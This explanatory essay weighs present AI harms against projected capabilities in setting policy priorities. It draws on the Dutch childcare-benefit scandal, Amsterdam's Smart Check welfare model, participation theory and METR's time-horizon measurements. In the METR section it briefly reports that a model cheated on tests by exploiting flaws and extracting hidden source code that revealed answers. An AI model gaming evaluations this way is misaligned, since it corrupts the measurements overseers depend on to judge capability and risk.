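# Present harms and future capabilities in setting AI policy priorities

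## Two ways of deciding what AI policy should address first

AI policy consists of the laws, standards, budgets and public agencies that governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The problems it could address vary widely. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Hiring and welfare software can treat some groups worse than others. Researchers also worry that later systems could help novices make biological weapons, or act in ways nobody can stop. Legislatures and regulators have limited time and staff, so governments have to decide which problems to address first.

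People decide what AI policy should address first in two broad ways. The *present-harm framing* bases priorities on documented harms and the conditions people live under now. The *future-capability framing* bases them on what people expect AI systems to be able to do, judging from trends in the systems' abilities.

### Evidence, time, people and remedies

The two framings differ most over evidence. People working in the present-harm framing want a record, such as an audit, a court ruling, a file of complaints or a count of the people harmed. People working in the future-capability framing will also act on laboratory tests of new models, forecasts, and a *capability trajectory*, which is a measured trend in what AI systems can do, extended into the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, describes an "evidence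 dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on rules for the most capable general-purpose models, quotes a stronger warning from an earlier *International AI Safety Report* that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting could make mitigation impossible.

Deciding how much proof to demand is therefore a choice about priorities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, and that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. Tobacco is an imperfect precedent, because by 1965 epidemiologists had spent fifteen years linking smoking to lung cancer, while no comparable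 data exist for a disaster that has never occurred.

The two approaches cover different periods because they rely on different evidence. A record of harm runs up to the present, while a trend can be projected some years ahead. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

The two framings also differ in whom they concern. The present-harm framing usually concerns an *affected community*, a group whose members share a harm or risk because of where they live, what work they do, or how an authority or company classifies them. The future-capability framing often concerns everybody, including, for some writers, people not yet born.

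Research papers provide some evidence, at least by proxy, of the remedies each side would ask of a government. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and only they discussed equitable decision-making, institutional transparency and methods for involving the people concerned. The safety papers anticipated risks from capabilities, and their distinctive remedies were technical, such as inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning. In law, the present-harm framing tends towards rights of appeal, audits, compensation and limits on particular uses, while the future-capability framing tends towards testing before release, duties to report dangerous abilities and, at the extreme,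 a halt to training.

### Where the split came from

People already disagreed sharply about this ten years ago. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described how the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, along with warnings from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, had drawn public attention to the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Many AI researchers objected to this attention, and Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The claim that attention to existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) takes attention or resources from present harms is now called the *distraction argument*.

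Several writers tried to end the division before it became entrenched. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the sides "presentist" and "futurist" and thought they were having the wrong dispute. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that policies and collaborations formed around today's problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on those problems could use forecasting by those focused on the long term. *Bridging the gap* (2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people agreeing on a measure while still disagreeing about the reasons for it.

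The most useful of these attempts took the vocabulary apart. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that "near-term" and "long-term" ran together four separate matters:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with current systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or lie far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well anyone understands the problem.
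- **Extremity:** whether to look at effects of every size or to favour the very large ones.

Present and future concerns differ along several spectrums, and a problem can fall near the present end of one and the future end of another. For example, software already in use that relies on large amounts of data might slowly change what people expect of privacy. A researcher who divides the field into two camps will easily miss this distant effect of a current capability. The camps' labels have also caused misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it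 yet.

The old labels have also become less accurate over time. Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but some of those risks, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, already have documented cases. A priority based on capabilities may concern risks only a month away. It seems better to define the framings by the reasons people give for a priority than by a date.

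### Tendencies that many people share

Few people fit either description completely. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. But among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed. That count is generous because the study sorted authors by keywords, and a single ethics term in a safety researcher's work was enough to put them in the mixed group. Still, it conflicts with the picture of two hostile camps.

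Open conflict between the two fields is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the papers they studied by how each treated the other field, and checked by hand every paper it placed in an unusual class. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field, and only 32 rejected its framing outright.

Institutions also mix the two framings or divide the work among themselves. The 2025 edition of the international safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these topics, partly to complement a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers human rights, child safety and the environment, according to UN News (2026). It also warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the United Nations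 (2026) announcement.

### An expected-harm calculation, and what it omits

A natural response to all this is to do the sum. The numbers here are invented. Problem A, say a faulty benefits system, is certain to harm 10,000 people every year. Problem B, say an attack that a future model makes possible, has a chance *p* of happening in any given year and would harm 50 million people. The expected number harmed is the probability multiplied by the number of people:

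- Problem A: 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 a year
- Problem B: *p* × 50,000,000 a year

The two are equal when *p* = 10,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. If *p* is 0.01%, problem B harms an expected 5,000 people a year and A ranks first. If *p* is 0.1%, B harms an expected 50,000 and ranks well ahead. At the break-even point, putting B first would be politically awkward, because a decade would pass without the disaster about 99.8% of the time. The government would almost always have no visible result from its choice, while A harmed 100,000 people in that time.

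The calculation also gives every person equal weight. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that some people believe society should help the worst off first, and that some believe it has a special duty to people alive today. Suppose all of A's victims are very poor and a government gives harm to very poor people five times the usual weight. The break-even point rises to 0.1%. But a disaster on B's scale would hit poor people too. If they make up a tenth of the 50 million, the same weighting raises the break-even point to only about 0.07%, which is less than a fivefold increase.

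Priorities can also depend on whether a harm can be undone. A government can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it may not be able to restore a home or marriage lost as a result, and it cannot reverse a death. People usually cite irreversibility as a reason to act on future catastrophes, and for extinction the argument is plainly right. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that it also applies to present systems if the injustices they spread have lasting consequences for inequality.

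The uncertainty of *p* is probably the largest difficulty, since there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate it. If one expert puts it at 0.001% a year and another at 1%, problem B comes to either 500 expected victims or 500,000, one figure below A's and the other above it. Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the higher one dominates. A minister who thinks the second expert has only one chance in fifty of being right still arrives at an average just above 0.02%. Some would call it ordinary prudence to act on that average, as people do when they insure a house, while others would object to basing a budget on a number with almost no evidence behind it. Many disagreements between the framings seem to come from this question, which more arithmetic will not settle.

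Finally, the size of a problem is little indication of how much a policy can reduce it. Suppose *p* is 0.1%, so that B is five times as large as A. A given budget could halve problem A, sparing 5,000 people a year. The same budget spent on B would lower *p* by a twentieth, sparing 2,500 in expectation, so it would do more good spent on the smaller problem. Similar doubts underlie the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark, quoted by Prunkl and Whittlestone, that he does not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The reply is that a prevention policy may take years to build, and if so, its cost today is a poor guide to its cost in an emergency.

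Each of these omissions requires a judgement about values or about evidence that experts dispute, so it matters who helps make those judgements.

### From being informed to holding a vote

A *participatory process* is any organised way for people outside government to shape a decision, from written comments to a binding vote. The usual scale for judging these processes comes from American city planning. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) draws on federal programmes against urban poverty, including Model Cities, which Arnstein had advised. It defines citizen participation as citizen power and ranks eight forms of it by how far people without power can determine the outcome.

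| Rung | What people get | Arnstein's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a committee that exists to win their support | Urban renewal committees where officials advised the citizens |
| 2. Therapy | Correction of their own supposed failings | Child-care classes for a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent it home |
| 3. Informing | One-way information, often late | An official in Providence answering a complaint about the siting of playgrounds with technical talk of costs |
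| 4. Consultation | A chance to give an opinion, with no assurance that it will count | A show of hands among 300 New Haven residents on whether they favoured a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | A right to advise, while officials keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor residents on a board with an elite majority |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Five of eleven seats for residents in Philadelphia, with money for their own staff |
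| 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto | Eleven of twenty-one seats for a neighbourhood corporation in New Haven |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | A farmers' cooperative in Alabama with an elected board |

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She acknowledged that this was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and she thought real life might need 150 rungs.

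Participation on a low rung of Arnstein's ladder can still change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the plan changed to creating credit institutions. Arnstein gives this as an example of consultation, a rung where residents had no guarantee that their views would count. The results of consultation also depend on who writes the questions. In survey after survey, poor mothers asked for small playgrounds without knowing that free health insurance might have been an option.

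Writers on AI have used the ladder mostly to criticize existing practice. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users of AI systems no higher than informing or consultation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds many supposedly participatory projects stuck in the middle, with surveys and one-off consultations that create no enforceable right to influence anything. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects, of which 39 were community-led and only 6 were public consultations. These figures don't refute the critics, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excluded much of what the critics describe. Nor does Mushkani present the map as a census. The more telling result is about timing, with people helping to define the problem in 85 projects but to develop the model in only 9.

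### Who gets the invitation

The way a priority is framed may help decide who takes part in making policy. If a harm has known victims, an agency can find them through a list of claimants, a union, or the neighborhood around the site. No such list exists for a risk that falls on everyone, so a government will tend to turn to experts or to a random sample of the population.

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), a study of attempts to involve the public in general-purpose AI models, argues that it is fairly clear whom to consult in a specific setting such as healthcare. Clinicians, patient groups and communities that the health system already serves badly can speak from experience about, for instance, known biases in how doctors assess pain. But attempts to shape a general-purpose model ask people to reason about hypothetical and distant situations. A teacher can say much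 more about a tutoring program in her own classroom than about whether a model should rank respect above clarity. *Going public* (2023) describes a related difficulty for AI companies, which have to decide who "the public" is when their products affect many publics in many regions.

The literature that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh surveyed fits the pattern, but only loosely. Methods for involving stakeholders were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that researchers in both fields regard asking actual stakeholders for safety requirements as critical, and the ethics conferences may simply have inherited a tradition of participatory design.

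The choice of experts could also affect how policymakers frame the problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts and join political discussions. They want "AI safety" to cover every harm from AI, and object to the common practice of limiting it to catastrophes from future systems. A ministry that adopts the narrow meaning will invite people who study catastrophes, and can expect their advice to be about those risks.

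Two rival explanations do not involve framing. The first is ownership. *Participation in the age of foundation models* also blames the companies that control the largest models and have little incentive to share decisions about them. The second is organisation. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities where residents gained a significant share of power, and in all but one of those, residents had to make angry demands to get it. On either account, officials could know exactly whom a system had harmed and still not consult them, and people facing a risk that everyone shares could get a vote by organising for one.

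## Dutch welfare algorithms: harms with known victims

For years, Dutch authorities have used risk scores to decide whose welfare claims to check. The tax authority's checks on childcare benefit ended in a national scandal, and the state is still compensating the victims. Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare model without the same faults, and sought advice from a council that included benefit recipients. Evidence of present harm should be most able to guide policy well in cases like these, because investigators could find the people concerned and examine the software.

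### How the tax authority scored families

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the national data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, paid claims before checking them and recovered any overpayment later. From 2011 it focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

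In 2013 the office's staff built a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how it worked. Each month, before payment, the model gave every pending claim a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on thousands of earlier claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave most weight to the features that best distinguished correct claims from incorrect ones. For childcare these included the type of care, the distance between home and carer, income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. The average score was 0.05. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, as many as staffing allowed, without knowing the score or why the model had picked the claim.

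Another feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Staff had included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned this feature in 2013, concluding that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects. The office removed the feature from the childcare model only in October 2018, when it had lost most of its predictive value.

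The model selected claims for an official to review but never stopped a payment by itself. Selection delayed a new applicant's money, sometimes by months. The officials applied the law strictly, and until late 2019 they could stop and reclaim a parent's benefit because a document was missing or because the parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid.

A second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), reported that officials had manually checked about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry had also found another feature linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen number, which the office used to tell how long someone had been in the country. Officials had passed the risk scores to fraud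 investigators, which an earlier letter to parliament had denied.

### How the discrimination came to light

People who worked with the families provided the first evidence. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half its parents lost their benefit. Nearly all of the parents who lost it were of foreign origin.

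The data protection authority asked the tax authority about tip-offs it had received in April and July 2017. The tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the head of the benefits office admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. By then, the National Ombudsman had found the office's approach disproportionately harsh.

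In its July 2020 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three unlawful uses of nationality. The office had kept second nationalities it did not need, used nationality as a feature in the model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The government had resigned over the scandal earlier that year.

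### How much of the harm came from the model

By the usual count, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The official evidence casts doubt on the claim in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the nonprofit investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, that an algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal.

In December 2024 the benefits office published *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of what happened to people after the model selected them. The model selected nearly 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. The state has recognised only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people behind those claims as victims of the scandal. They make up roughly one in six of the 35,000 victims.

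The office's staff then compared 1,200 files from the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. After excluding childcare files chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, they found victims in 146 of 500 childcare files from the model and 145 of 500 from the other check. The study also shows one way families lost money. By law, officials had to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, but they sent one in only 71 of the 221 childcare files from the model in which a parent had not fully answered a request for information.

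This reduces the model's share of the blame, but by less than it seems to. The office was investigating itself, although two outside professors checked the method, and the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. The study also did not examine whether the model's selections were justified. If every check was harsh, a model that selected more poor and foreign parents for checks exposed them to more harm, even if officials then treated everyone alike. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that use of the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The most defensible reading is that strict law and suspicious officials caused most of the harm, and that the model affected who suffered it.

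### Compensation in 2026

The list of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them at least €30,000, a total of at least €600 million. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer for help as a result. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

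The state has finished nearly all its full assessments of parents' claims, but many recognised victims are also entitled to payment for further damage, which is slow to arrive. Four in five of these victims choose a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where they can tell their story, over a faster government website. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month but must complete 675 if everyone entitled is to receive an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At the current pace, more than half of those still waiting would miss the deadline. Moinat (2026) told the government in a parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, that parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claims.

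The children's losses are harder to repair. Some children went into care, and the state promised to review their files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now. That same month, an independent examination linked the psychological problems of one couple and their children to the scandal. Their lawyer called it the first such finding in a civil case, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026). On 25 November, a court in The Hague ruled that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

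### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare scandal broke. Caseworkers were deciding which benefit applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit a home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a higher share of cases. It hoped to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

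The most detailed accounts come from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters the model and, because privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' data, ran their tests on that data for them.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

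The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the investigators' own prejudices. Another problem was that officials had marked more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, about two years into the project. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

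The council had three objections, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site. It considered features such as year of birth discriminatory. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch very few people, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also complained that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

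The developers removed age, reduced the number of features, and carried on. On Arnstein's ladder, letting people advise while officials keep the decision is called placation. Here the advice changed the model's inputs but not whether the city would use a model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but two of the three objections concerned privacy and democratic control, which a more accurate or fairer model would not have addressed.

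The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte also advised on the project, and all three approved it. The elected city council did not hear about it until March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

The council wrote its letter before the city had tested the model for bias. The city ran the first test in May 2022, on real applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the cases Smart Check had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

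Lighthouse Reports calculated how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four common definitions of fairness:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
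| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear the same burden of them.

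That choice had a drawback, because when the share of people who merit investigation differs between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 354 correctly and 177 wrongly, so 33% of its flags were wrong. For 1,000 Dutch applicants the figures were 209 and 137, so 40% were wrong. If the city cut the wrong flags against non-Dutch applicants to 137 and kept all the correct ones, 28% of the flags against them would be wrong. The gap in the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) would then nearly double, from about 6 percentage points to 12.

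The model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children grew, and the bias against men remained.

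### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the summer of 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, now with real consequences for the people it flagged. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found that these investigations were barely more likely than the old ones to find a real problem.

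The extra investigations probably happened because the model was trained on a set in which most cases merited investigation. Such a model will flag too many ordinary applicants unless someone raises the threshold. Nobody has properly explained why the bias reversed, though some of the reversal could be chance, given the small number of applications.

The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both verdicts lack a parallel comparison group, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

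In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher advising the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped it because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. He later told the city council that continuing would have been very difficult to justify after the pilot showed "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

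Smart Check ended because of the pilot's results, not because of the Participation Council's objection twenty months earlier. The objection may have mattered indirectly, since it put a warning about discrimination on record and Groot Wassink expected criticism from other parties if the city continued. But the city had planned to decide after the pilot, and it would very probably have continued over the council's protest if the results had been good. Even after the bad results, De Koning and some colleagues wanted another year of testing.

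In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not connect the abolition with Smart Check. A year later the city set up a successor under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The city executive appoints its six to twelve members, and it gets more practical help than the old council, including staff to write up its advice. The executive must consider that advice if it arrives on time but does not have to follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, so that other people get a turn.

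Stopping the model did not end the discrimination either. The city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. The city had asked her and other advocates about a solution it had already chosen, but they would have started with different problems: benefits that lag behind the cost of living, recipients' duty to document every change in their lives, and the city's distrust of them.

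### What a record of harm can and cannot do

The childcare scandal shows why people put so much trust in documented harm. Investigators could trace a parent's loss to a missing reminder letter, a strict reading of the law or a feature in the model, and then recommend a specific change. The regulator could fine a minister because it had dates and files. Children could sue the state because they could show what had happened to them, whereas a forecast gives a court no comparable evidence.

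But the record took seven years to build, from the deputy ombudsman's doubts in 2013 to the data protection authority's report, and the model was scoring families for most of that time. The tax authority's false answer in 2017 caused some of the delay, which shows how heavily a regulator that waits for proof of harm depends on the honesty of whoever holds the files.

The count of known victims also depends on victims noticing. Applicants and their advisers brought only 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals over the nearly 93,000 claims the benefits office's model selected, even though most of those claims ended in a cut or a stop. Some of the cuts were no doubt correct. But in the childcare files that staff later sampled, 46 of 67 objections or requests for review succeeded, so other parents might well have won if they had tried. The officials handling a claim did not know why the model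 had picked it, so a parent who asked was unlikely to find out. Lighthouse Reports examined a similar model in Rotterdam and found that few of the people under investigation realised an automated system had scored them. People who blame bad luck or a hostile official will not file a complaint about an algorithm, so they are not counted among its victims.

Amsterdam shows that evidence of harm does not always come too late. Because of the earlier scandals, its officials knew to test for bias by nationality, and they found it in a trial that affected nobody's benefits, before the EU passed its 2024 rules for high-risk uses of AI. But in a trial like this, testers find only what they look for. The city never checked whether Smart Check was unfair to parents, although an older Amsterdam fraud scorecard had counted parenthood as a risk factor. The reporters found that bias afterwards. If testers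 can miss a problem that their own city's records pointed to, they are even less likely to find a kind of harm that no system has yet caused.

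## Capability trends as a reason to act early

The Dutch record of harm took seven years to build, and no such record can exist for abilities that AI systems do not have yet. People who want governments to act sooner rely instead on trends in what AI systems can do. The best-known trend comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them.

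### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do them as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
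2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The set contained about 230 tasks in March 2026, according to METR (2026).
3. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person would need.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *time horizon*.

The curve gives a model's predicted chance of success on a task as 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*), where *t* is the number of hours the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon in hours, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a *b* of 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

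The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot track easy and hard tasks separately. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that if a new model improves only on the hardest tasks, the curve flattens, and the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time may appear to shrink.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work unsupervised. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two hours, because the people METR timed had no background in the project and so worked at about the speed of a new hire or a freelancer.

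### How fast the horizon is growing

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour in early 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours and twenty minutes that November. These figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend begins:

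| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon has doubled about every seven months over the whole period, but recently every three to four months. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the new tasks, which lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones.

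The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If horizons double every four months, the ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart. METR's task set has few long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

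Cheating has also made the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

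*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of measurements that METR published on 20 November. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially and gives four months as the doubling time on METR's earlier chart.

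### From a doubling time to a deadline

The difference between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time compounds. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon today. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would double six times in 24 months and reach 2 × 2⁶ = 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. With a seven-month doubling time, it would double about 3.4 times and reach roughly 22 hours, or less than three working days.

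| Months from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 | 128 hours | 22 hours |
| 36 | 1,024 hours | 71 hours |

Suppose a government wants to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before any model can do a week's work (40 hours), and the law would take 24 months to draft, pass and bring into force. At the faster rate, models would reach 40 hours in about 17 months, so even a government that started today would be about seven months late. It would need a stopgap, such as a voluntary agreement or a reporting duty under existing law. At the slower rate, models would take about 30 months, so the government could spend about six months gathering evidence first and still finish in time.

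The example assumes that the trend continues and that 40 hours is the right threshold. Nobody knows what horizon makes a model dangerous, and the threshold probably differs between risks. A 50% success rate would be too low for a hospital but might be enough for a criminal who can keep trying until an attack works.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

METR's original tasks all have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on work of that kind. Much of the work that matters to policy, including choosing which research to pursue, has no such answer. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, models are improving at this kind of work too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models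 such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

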